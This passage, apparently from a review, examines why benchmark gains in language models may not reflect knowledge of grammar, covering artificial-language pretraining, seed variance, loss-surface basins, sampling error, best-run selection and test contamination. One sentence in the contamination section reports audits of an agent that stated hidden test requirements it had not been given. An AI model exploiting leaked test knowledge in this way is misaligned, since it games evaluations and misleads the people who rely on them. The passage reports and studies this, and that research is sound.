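Piano music contains no Spanish words or grammar, so the gain from it can't be knowledge of a particular language. But the result doesn't fit a purely geometric explanation either, although Prasanna and colleagues cited it in support of one. The weights were frozen, so they can't have helped by being a good starting point for training. They must already have computed something useful for Spanish, probably a way to connect a symbol with a relevant earlier one. That is the only thing a model can learn from the corpus of crossing pairs beyond symbol frequencies, and pretraining on that corpus helped as much as pretraining on the nested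 one.

All twelve natural languages did better than any of the non-linguistic material, and perplexity tended to be lower the closer a language's grammar was to that of Spanish. Among the Indo-European languages, a simple count of grammatical differences accounted for 83 percent of the variation in perplexity. Shared words can't explain the pattern, because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky gave each language its own vocabulary, and even a word spelled the same in both languages counted as two different words.

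*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also reports transfer from music to language and attributes it to the attention weights. It suggests that following a theme through its development and return is like linking a subject to a distant verb. The analogy is plausible, but the paired-symbol results suggest that much of the benefit doesn't require structure as rich as a musical theme.

### Artificial languages

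Ri and Tsuruoka extended the comparison to Transformers in *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (2022). They trained small three-layer models on 12.8 million sentences of invented tokens, froze them and tested them on English. Models pre-trained on tokens that were independent of one another tended to do worse than models with random weights, especially among the LSTMs. A follow-up test suggested that this was because they had learned to discard information about the surrounding tokens, which never helped them predict anything. So moving the weights away from their random values is not enough to make pre-training help.

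Another of their languages gave every sentence a random topic that made some tokens more likely than others. Certain tokens therefore tended to appear together, but in no particular order, much like the words in Sinha and colleagues' shuffled text. This language helped models predict English words but not parse English sentences, which means identifying which words depend on which. For parsing, the models needed material with linked pairs of tokens.

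Nesting made a difference here. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky had marked a pair by repeating the same symbol, as in "5 … 5". Ri and Tsuruoka argued that related words in a real sentence are usually different, such as "I" and "am", so they used pairs of different tokens. With these pairs, the Transformer's perplexity on English was lower after nested material (160.6) than after material where pairs could cross (175.7). With repeated symbols, it was higher after nested material (212.4) than after crossing material (191.9). The value of hierarchy therefore seems to depend on details of the artificial language that have little to do with hierarchy.

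Ri and Tsuruoka proposed that what transfers is "position-aware context dependence", the knowledge that a token's neighbours at particular positions help identify it. A model that has learned this can use "the" to recognise the next word as a noun once it knows some English. If they are right, Prasanna and colleagues were too strict in excluding attention to neighbouring words from the patterns that might be linguistic.

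### Brackets before English

In the experiments with frozen models, artificial material replaced natural language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, instead used it before normal pre-training on English. They trained GPT-style models with 160 million weights on artificial material for 500 steps, then on English for 10,000 steps, during which all the weights could change.

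The most useful starting material was a language of 64 kinds of bracket, in which every bracket must close but different kinds may cross, as in "([{])}". After English training, models that had started with these brackets had a loss of 3.741, compared with 3.780 for models that had not. Training on English for an extra 500 steps instead lowered the loss only to 3.754, and starting with random strings of numbers raised it to 3.798. Imitations of the bracket corpus that reproduced only its short-range statistics also did worse than the corpus itself, so the matching rule mattered. With a model of a billion weights, starting with brackets cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by 33 percent, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion.

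The effect on grammar was much smaller. Hu and colleagues used BLiMP, a test that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy. The brackets raised accuracy from 71.0 to 71.8 percent, a gain smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.1 points. Random strings gave 71.2 percent. The brackets made English easier to learn, but these scores are weak evidence that the brackets improved the models' grammar.

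The saving in tokens isn't dependable either. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out that the 33 percent figure came from a single run. They tried the same idea on models based on Llama 3, using six European languages, two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and three random seeds per set-up. Their smallest models covered 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokenizer. All three seeds gave a gain in 20 of these and a loss in six, and in the other 22 the outcome depended on the seed.

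English did best, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, so this study partly supports Hu and colleagues. In the other five languages, only 13 of 40 combinations gave consistent gains. One combination, nested brackets of 128 kinds with Llama's tokenizer, gave consistent gains in all six languages.

Riazhskykh and colleagues also checked whether the gains depended on the languages' grammar. If training on crossing brackets teaches a model to handle crossing links between words, languages with more such links should benefit more. The researchers found no stable relationship, and almost none between the gains and more than 20 other linguistic properties. This counts against the idea that bracket training supplies a specific piece of grammar. The results fit better with a general improvement in the model's starting point that is sensitive to chance and to how the tokenizer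 splits numbers.

### Keeping only the size of the weights

A stricter control keeps only the rough scale of the pre-trained weights. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, took the mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer of GPT-2 and filled a new network with random numbers that had the same statistics. The resulting network contains no knowledge of English or anything else.

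They froze the main body of each network, trained only a small fraction of its weights, and tested it on a task that didn't involve language: recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations, recognising images or classifying proteins.

| Task | GPT-2's weights | Only their mean and spread | Default random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling bit strings | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| List operations | 38.4% | 37.4% | 34.3% |
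| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Protein families | 12.7% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 68.2% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one grey pixel at a time | 38.6% | 33.1% | 36.1% |

Pre-training on English helped with proteins and photographs, where English grammar is no use. On four of the tasks, a network with random weights that matched the statistics of the pre-trained weights got half or more of the benefit of pre-training. But on both versions of the photograph task, it did worse than a network with default random weights. Lu and colleagues concluded that better initial statistics can't replace language pre-training.

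The closest equivalent for language tasks is in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), by Chen, Frankle and colleagues. They shuffled BERT's pre-trained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Before shuffling, they had pruned the networks by 40 to 90 percent, depending on the task, and the pruned networks could still match the full BERT with their weights unshuffled.

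| Starting weights | MNLI | Quora question pairs | SQuAD (reading comprehension) | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 82.6 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 53.8 |
| Pre-trained, shuffled within layers | 70.1 | 79.2 | 24.2 | 4.0 |
| New random values | 61.0 | 77.0 | 18.6 | 0.0 |

The shuffled weights recovered 42 percent of the gap between random and pre-trained weights on MNLI, 17 percent on the Quora pairs, 8 percent on SQuAD and 7 percent on CoLA, the grammar task. So a substantial part of BERT's advantage over an untrained network on MNLI doesn't come from knowledge of language, while nearly all of its advantage on CoLA depends on how the weights are arranged.

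The figures for the shuffled and random weights have no error ranges and appear to come from single runs. A failed fine-tuning run can also produce a zero on CoLA, so the random network's score may not be due only to a lack of grammatical knowledge.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of pre-training remains as the pre-training becomes simpler. They used a T5 model with 60 million weights and six tasks, including summarisation, reading comprehension and turning questions into database-style queries. They set the random network's performance at 0 percent and the ordinary pre-trained T5's at 100 percent.

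| Preparation before fine-tuning | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Pre-training on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps | 77% |
| Pre-training to delete repeated tokens ("a a c b a b" becomes "a c b") | 65% |
| Pre-training to copy random tokens | 46% |
| Random weights with the mean and spread of the model that deletes repeats | 39% |
| Default random weights, with one setting lowered | 21% |

The single setting scales each token's vector before it enters an attention mechanism. Its default value is 1.0, but it fell below 0.4 in most layers of the models pre-trained on synthetic tasks. Starting it at 0.2 raised accuracy on one query-writing task from 38.6 to 56.4 percent, while the pre-trained T5 reached 81.0 percent.

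Changing one number can't teach a model any English, so an untrained network with default settings is a misleading baseline. It does badly partly because it is hard to train, so comparing it with a pre-trained model overstates what pre-training taught. This affects earlier comparisons of this kind, including Hao and colleagues' plots. The difficulty of training may also explain why RoBERTa gained six points on MNLI from pre-training on words sampled only by frequency.

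Still, pre-training on real text worked better than pre-training on any synthetic task. Ten thousand steps on Wikipedia helped more than ten thousand steps of deleting repeats, and the gap was widest in reading comprehension, where the scores were 67.1 and 48.3 percent. Ordinary text pre-training did best even at translating Java to C# and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction.

### Why both explanations can be true

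The two explanations concern different properties of the same weights, namely what they compute and how easily training can change them. How much each contributes depends on the task. In Chen and colleagues' results, the scale of the weights accounts for much of the gain on MNLI and very little on CoLA. A better starting point can therefore explain much of a record on a benchmark made mostly of tasks like MNLI, even if the model also encodes more grammar.

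All these controls compare a pre-trained model with an untrained or oddly trained one, not one record-holder with the next, so they don't show how much of RoBERTa's eight-point lead over BERT came from knowledge of language. Both models had sensible weight statistics and long training on real English, so the crudest starting-point effects are less likely to explain the gap.

Hu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a starting point becoming part of how a model processes language. After training the model on brackets, and before any English, they identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other half, replacing each head's output with its average. With only the bracket heads active, the model predicted English and judged grammaticality better than with a random half of the heads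 or with only the other half. It did worse than the full model, and the loss was greater for word forms than for syntax and meaning, as one would expect of heads that had first learned to match pairs.

When English training began, those heads were only a helpful starting point and contained no knowledge of English. By the end, they helped distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

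## Training runs with equal scores and different use of grammar

Two copies of a model can start from the same pre-trained weights, train on the same examples and reach the same score, yet differ in how much grammar they use. This can happen when several rules give the same answer on most test items. Suppose two models differ only in how they treat MNLI hypotheses made up of words from the premise. One always answers "entailment", and the other checks who did what to whom. They disagree only where the overlap is misleading. If such items are as rare in MNLI's development set as Tu and colleagues found in its training set, they make up about 18 of 9,815 items, and getting all 18 wrong would lower a model's score by only 0.2 points.

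So few training items separate the two rules that the training loss hardly favours either, and chance can decide which one a model learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports on 270 small Transformers trained on a task whose training items fitted more than one rule. On new kinds of strings, the one-layer models fell into two groups. Those that checked whether two symbols occurred equally often scored 0 percent, while those that looked only at the first symbol scored about 55 percent.

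### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured the effect of chance on a real language task by fine-tuning the smaller BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pre-trained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the small classification table on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

The copies performed almost identically on MNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the items on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

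The runs differed much more on HANS, a test set in which judging by word overlap often gives the wrong answer. The table covers the five kinds of item in which the hypothesis reuses scattered words from the premise but does not follow from it. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Construction | Example | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors." / "The doctors saw the manager." | 4% | 41% | 76% |
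| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctor." | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw." / "The banker called the tourists." | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists." / "The presidents saw the tourists." | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers." / "The senators helped the managers." | 0% | 1% | 4% |

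Accuracy varied most on sentences with a prepositional phrase, where one copy scored 4 percent and another 76. The copies' MNLI scores were at most 1.2 points apart. Over all five constructions, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent. The original HANS study had reported 16 percent for the five constructions together and zero for subject-object swaps, apparently from a single run. Another run of the same recipe could have made BERT look noticeably better.

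All 100 copies failed on passives, so none had mastered the grammar involved. They differed in how heavily they relied on word overlap. They mostly failed on the other two groups of HANS items where the overlap rules give the wrong answer, scoring 1 to 14 percent on one and 3 to 24 percent on the other.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many minima that a network like BERT is equally likely to reach, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine where it ends up. To reduce this variation, they proposed using models with stronger built-in preferences among rules, or training sets that cover more constructions. They expected even more variation if pre-training were repeated too.

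### Barriers between the copies

If this explanation is right, copies that treat grammar differently should sit in different low regions of the loss surface. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, researchers tested this on the same 100 copies by drawing a straight line between the weights of two models:

θ<sub>α</sub> = αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>.

At α = 1 the result is model A, at α = 0 it is model B, and at α = 0.5 every weight is the average of the two. This is called linear interpolation. The loss barrier is the most by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

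barrier = max<sub>α</sub> [L(θ<sub>α</sub>) − (αL(θ<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − α)L(θ<sub>B</sub>))].

A network with two weights shows how it works. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. Let the input be 1 and the correct output 1, with a loss of half the squared error. Models A = (1, 1), B = (2, 0.5) and C = (−1, −1) all output 1, so each has a loss of zero. The loss is highest halfway along the line in both of these cases:

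- A to B: the halfway weights are (1.5, 0.75), the output is 1.125, and the loss is ½ × 0.125² = 0.008
- A to C: the halfway weights are (0, 0), the output is 0, and the loss is ½ × 1² = 0.5

A and B are practically in the same basin, while a barrier of 0.5 separates A from C. But all three models compute the same function, so a barrier alone doesn't show that two models behave differently. The researchers therefore checked whether rearranging the neurons inside the BERT copies would line them up better, and found that it wouldn't. They also needed HANS to test whether the barriers were related to grammar.

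Their final measure, the convexity gap, is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, so it also detects a rise in loss within a dip. If the loss along the line runs 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40, 0.50, it never rises above its value at the ends, but the stretch between the two low points contains a barrier of 0.08. They calculated the gap for pairs of copies from the loss on 512 MNLI items, then used a clustering program to group copies with small gaps between them.

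The program found two basins, with 88 copies in one and 12 in the other. On the HANS items where scattered word overlap is misleading, the larger group averaged 30.1 percent and the smaller 9.6 percent. The best of the 12 scored about 16 percent. On MNLI, the larger group averaged 84.4 percent and the smaller 83.9 percent.

The researchers call the larger basin syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware. The best evidence for these names comes from HANS items that test whether a model wrongly accepts any complete clause of the premise. Copies that avoided this mistake tended to be in the smaller basin. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words can't follow a rule about clauses. Some of the larger basin's mistakes therefore required an ability to recognise clauses, so its copies were not simply better at grammar.

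The clustering used only the loss on MNLI, and convexity gaps on the MNLI training data also predicted HANS accuracy. A copy's basin predicted its HANS accuracy, but the sharpness of its minimum was again a poor predictor. Here the geometry of the loss surface indicates whether a model uses sentence structure, so the geometric and linguistic explanations of good scores need not conflict, and an explanation based on basins can also be one based on grammar.

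The two basins explain only part of the variation. Within the larger one, HANS accuracy still had a standard deviation of 11 points. The basins also differed in MNLI accuracy by 2.5 times the standard deviation within the larger group, so the ordinary score gave some indication of the split. In similar experiments on CoLA, only one of 48 copies fell outside the main basin, and it did better than the rest on sentences from unfamiliar sources. Copies of RoBERTa formed no clear clusters on MNLI and did much better than BERT on the word-overlap items, which may mean that longer pre-training makes the choice of strategy less arbitrary.

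Which basin a copy ends up in may depend on the start of fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the new classification table alone before training the whole network, most of the barriers between BERT copies disappeared. Further training doesn't always correct a bad start. Among copies fine-tuned on the Quora question pairs, those near the edge of the weaker basin sometimes moved to the better one, but those near its centre became more firmly settled there.

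In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the difference inside the network. They joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another, using the ten copies with the best word-overlap scores on HANS and the ten with the worst. Joins in the first three quarters of the network hardly affected MNLI accuracy, whichever group the copies came from. Later joins clearly lowered accuracy when the copies came from different groups, but barely changed it when they came from the same group. The copies seem to have kept much the same information in their lower layers but used it differently in the last ones. This is consistent with the weaker copies having kept BERT's knowledge of grammar, although the experiment didn't test for that knowledge directly.

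### Comparing two published models

A published model is usually a single training run, so the difference between two models' scores partly reflects random variation between runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives a threshold for judging such differences. If a score varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 × σ. About 95 percent of these differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, so a smaller difference between two models could easily be chance.

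For the 100 copies of BERT, the rule sets very different thresholds on the two tests. On MNLI the standard deviation was about a quarter of a point, so a lead of 0.7 points is enough to rule out chance. On the HANS items where word overlap misleads, the standard deviation was 12 points, so the lead would have to be 33 points. A one-point lead on MNLI may therefore be repeatable, while a 20-point lead on those HANS items between the same two models may be due to chance. Averaging ten runs of each model would lower the HANS threshold to about 10 points.

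Comparisons across model sizes have the same problem. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models to add numbers, then tested them on numbers of lengths they had not trained on. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed formed a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Someone who trained one model of each size could see a sudden jump in score and credit it to scale, when the larger model had landed in the high-scoring group by chance.

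A barrier between two published models doesn't show whether they handle grammar differently. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight line without a barrier usually requires models that shared the early part of their training or had their weights rearranged to match. Models that different companies pre-trained from scratch will normally have a barrier between them whether or not they handle grammar alike, so the evidence has to come from grammar tests, preferably on several runs.

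### Repeating pre-training

The BERT experiment varied only fine-tuning, which current evaluations mostly skip. More recent studies have repeated the pre-training. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a set of ten training runs for each of five models with 14 to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was mostly stable across runs, and so was the accuracy of probes for parts of speech and sentence structure. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Runs with similar scores therefore got partly different questions right.

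*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of these models. The runs became less alike once they began to use context, even as each got better at prediction. Later, runs of the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but those of the smallest never did. The runs agreed more on function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. This suggests that the grammatical framework of English is among the more stable things a model learns.

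Three runs of a model with 3 billion weights support that view for common constructions but not for all of them. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained the model on 21 billion tokens with three seeds and tested it on ten general benchmarks and on the grammar test BLiMP. These are accuracies averaged over the second half of training:

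| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten general benchmarks | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| BLiMP, all constructions | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Agreement of determiner and noun | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Agreement of subject and verb | 86.2 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Quantifiers, such as "more than" | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

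Runs half a point apart on the general benchmarks differed by up to eight points on a single construction. Some of that is fluctuation within each run, because scores on these last two groups also moved by several points between checkpoints. The same study trained each seed again with brackets first. This raised the general average by 1.7 to 1.9 points every time, but the BLiMP score changed by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9. A researcher with a single run could have concluded that brackets help grammar slightly or that they harm it, depending on the seed.

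Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found much larger differences outside language. They pre-trained 278 small Transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, varying only the seed. The final losses were within 5 percent of each other. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task about angles, with cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world. The models scored between 7 and 50 percent on questions that mixed the two regions. Fine-tuning the same model with other seeds usually changed the result much less. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest pre-training loss were among the 15 that did best, so the loss was little help in choosing a good model.

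They traced the difference to the models' internal vectors. Training a poor model to match a good one's vectors raised its score to about 28 percent, but training it to match the good one's predictions didn't help. Scores also varied among the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million weights, from 30 to 54 percent on questions that required combining two separately learned facts. Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the effect persists in much larger pre-training runs.

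### Repeating post-training

Post-training can also make prompted models vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one post-training recipe with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 items. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error for a test of that size, which is about ±3.4 points. The usual error bar reflects only the choice of test items, so it would have made small differences between recipes look more reliable than they were.

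*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes models trained on the same instructions with three random seeds. Their scores varied less on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, than on tests of cognitive bias, where some seeds produced almost no bias and others a great deal.

Ginjala and colleagues found a sharper contrast in a model that transcribes speech. They adapted a system with a 2-billion-weight language model to recordings of people reading books aloud, repeating the training with six random seeds. Word error rates on new book recordings differed by only 0.04 points between seeds. On a collection of more varied speakers they differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the book recordings did worst. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups of speakers but didn't remove it. With an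 8-billion-weight language model, error rates differed by 0.06 points on the book recordings and 2.66 points on the varied speakers. The second gap may be smaller than the 2-billion-weight model's partly because they used only three seeds, which made an extreme run less likely.

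## How leaderboards select and report results

Random variation between training runs matters most when developers choose which run to publish. Developers also choose how to ask the questions, organisers score a limited number of test items, and the leaderboard averages several tasks into one number. Each step can create a gain in score or enlarge a small one without any change in what the model knows about a language.

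### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the questions its authors could have written. If a model would get a proportion *p* of all such questions right, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is the typical distance between the score and *p*. The entailment task RTE has 3,000 test items in GLUE, but Wang and colleagues gave it only 300 in SuperGLUE. For a model that gets 90 percent right, the standard error on 300 items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. About 95 percent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a model that scores 90 could easily have a true level of 87 or 93. On 1,000 items, roughly the size of CoLA's test set, the standard error is 0.9 points.

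Models on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely by pairing their answers. Suppose that on 1,000 items model A gets 910 right and model B gets 900. They disagree on 50 items, with A alone right on 30 and B alone right on 20. If the two models had answered different sets of questions, the standard error of A's lead would be 1.3 points. Because the questions are the same, only the disagreements matter, and the standard error falls to √((0.05 − 0.01²) / 1,000), or 0.7 points. A's one-point lead could still be chance. McNemar's test, the usual one for such data, gives (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

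| Test items | Standard error of one score of 90 | Of a one-point lead, different items | Of a one-point lead, same items | Smallest lead that rules out chance, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The last two columns assume that the models disagree on 5 percent of the items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes pairing as a "free" gain in precision, but the gain depends on how often the models agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired lead is usually about as large as that of a single score. Prompted models disagree so often partly because they generate answers at random, which means the same model may answer a question differently the second time. On HumanEval, a programming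 test with 164 problems, a lead between two models that score around 50 percent must reach 11 points without pairing, or 8 with it, to be statistically significant. Pairing and averaging several answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Researchers in the GLUE period rarely calculated how small a gain their tests could reliably detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the smallest true gain that each test would detect 80 percent of the time, and compared it with the average gain over a baseline in papers that claimed a record.

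| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain in record claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 146 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MNLI | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The typical claimed improvement was large enough to detect on RTE and MNLI, but not on the three smallest tests. ALBERT got nearly half of its record margin from four extra WNLI questions, a gain of 2.7 points, which is about half the smallest difference that test could reliably detect.

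Card and colleagues' estimates for GLUE cover only the tasks scored by accuracy, so they leave out CoLA, GLUE's one grammar task. CoLA is scored by a correlation, which is noisier. If half of the sentences were grammatical and the model accepted half of all the sentences, the correlation would equal 2 × accuracy − 1. A score of 68 would then mean 84 percent correct, and the standard error on 1,000 sentences would be 2.3 points, twice that of the accuracy. CoLA has more grammatical than ungrammatical sentences, so this is only a rough estimate, but it means a lead of two or three points on CoLA is weak evidence of better grammar.

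Published error bars can understate the uncertainty in a score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the data did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better. Adjacent models on a list of nearly 400 are bound to have close scores, though, and a gap of a hundred places may well reflect a real difference. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the general knowledge scores of only nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant.

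### The best of several equal runs

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good copies of a model, and their scores follow a normal distribution around the same mean. Each copy has a 93.3 percent chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933<sup>10</sup>, or 0.50. This means the best copy scores higher than that half the time. On average, the best of ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The average is 0.56 for the best of two copies, 1.97 for the best of 25 and 2.25 for the best of 50.

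Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CoLA 25 times with the revised recipe. The runs averaged 62.1, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so the best should have scored about 65.6. It scored 65.3. Reporting that run instead of the average adds 3.2 points, nearly as much as the 3.8 points by which T5 beat RoBERTa on CoLA. On the HANS items where word overlap misleads, McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the best of ten copies would beat the average by about 18.

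The chosen run keeps its advantage on new questions if it learned a better rule than the other runs, but loses it if it was only lucky on a small test. Either way, the gain does not come from better knowledge in the pre-trained model, because all the runs started from the same weights.

The same thing happens when many models compete for first place, because the leader is likely to be both good and lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the luck by repeatedly drawing a random subset of the test items, ranking all the models again, and measuring how much higher each winner scored on the subset than on the full test. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. When they chose the winner on half of each test and scored it again on the other half, the correction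 reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, had 173 entries and an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than that. The estimate comes from a single snapshot, so it is only a rough guide for earlier records. A private test set doesn't remove this bias, because the bias comes from chance and not from anyone having seen the questions.

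### Tuning, prompts and answer parsing

Developers usually spend more effort on their own model than on the one they compare it with. RoBERTa's GLUE entry combined five to seven fine-tuned models per task, after a search over fine-tuning settings. Developers who copy a baseline score from an older paper do no such search for the baseline.

Training budgets differ too. On MNLI, BERT scored 86.6. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture, scored 89.0 with a similar amount of text, 89.3 with ten times as much, and 90.2 after five times as many training steps on that larger collection. Two thirds of its lead came from changes that BERT's makers could also have made without much more text. In a blog post, Mitch Gordon (2021) argues that a single record score can't show which method is better, because almost any network improves with more data and computing power. He proposes that researchers report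 scores at several budgets and compare the curves.

When developers test a model by prompting it, they can also tune the wording of the question. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, cite an evaluation of 30 models, all of which were sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the choice and number of solved examples. A developer who tries many prompts and reports the best result benefits from selection, as does one who trains many copies of a model and reports the best. But Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings changed more between the subjects of the MMLU knowledge exam than between versions of the prompt.

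After a model responds, a program has to determine what its answer was. Suppose a test asks whether "The keys is lost" is acceptable English, and the program expects the single word "unacceptable". A model that replies "No, the verb should be plural" has shown that it knows the rule but scores zero. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that 81 percent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some items, and 21 percent required a special output format. They recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the format. Without such a check, a model's score on a grammar test can rise because its post-training taught it to give one-word answers.

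### Test items in the training data

Developers collect training text from the web, where benchmarks appear in data files, papers and discussions. A model trained on test items may have memorized the answers, a problem called leakage or contamination. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that training on rephrased test items also raises scores. Rogers and Luccioni point to a public index with 375 reports of contamination, and to a study in which GPT models did better on old benchmarks than on new ones.

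Leakage could also affect grammar tests. CoLA's sentences come from linguistics books and articles, which conventionally mark ungrammatical examples with an asterisk. A model's training data could therefore include both the sentences and the judgements, even though the test's answer file is private.

Developers can't see leakage in their usual measurements. As *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, the training loss falls and the benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model had really improved. Finding it takes another kind of test:

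- Membership inference checks whether a model finds a particular text more predictable than it should if it had never seen it.
- Withheld variants are versions of the test items that the benchmark's makers never published. A large drop on them suggests memorisation.
- Canary sets contain new items written after the developers finished collecting their training data.

Researchers have leaked benchmark items into training data on purpose to measure how much scores can rise. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights averaged 42.5 percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. When the fine-tuning data instead contained 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, the average rose to 53.3 percent. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 percent,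 so the leak raised the average more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data did.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) is more relevant to knowledge of language. In its experiments, heavy contamination raised models' accuracy by about 2 to more than 50 points but hardly changed their perplexity, which measures how well they predict text.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem has recently grown worse. It cites audits of an agent that, in 23 percent of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given, which its predecessor had never done. It also reports that when four public base models were prompted with a few items from each of 20 benchmarks, some wrote out other test items in full, with the answers. This matters for claims about linguistic knowledge because testing base models directly is the usual way to avoid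 the effects of post-training.

The paper proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model gets 90 of 100 items right and 15 of the 90 had leaked, its adjusted score is 75. That is probably too low, since the model might have answered some of the 15 correctly anyway, but the two scores give a range.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by votes instead of an answer key. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants there and published a score for only one. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

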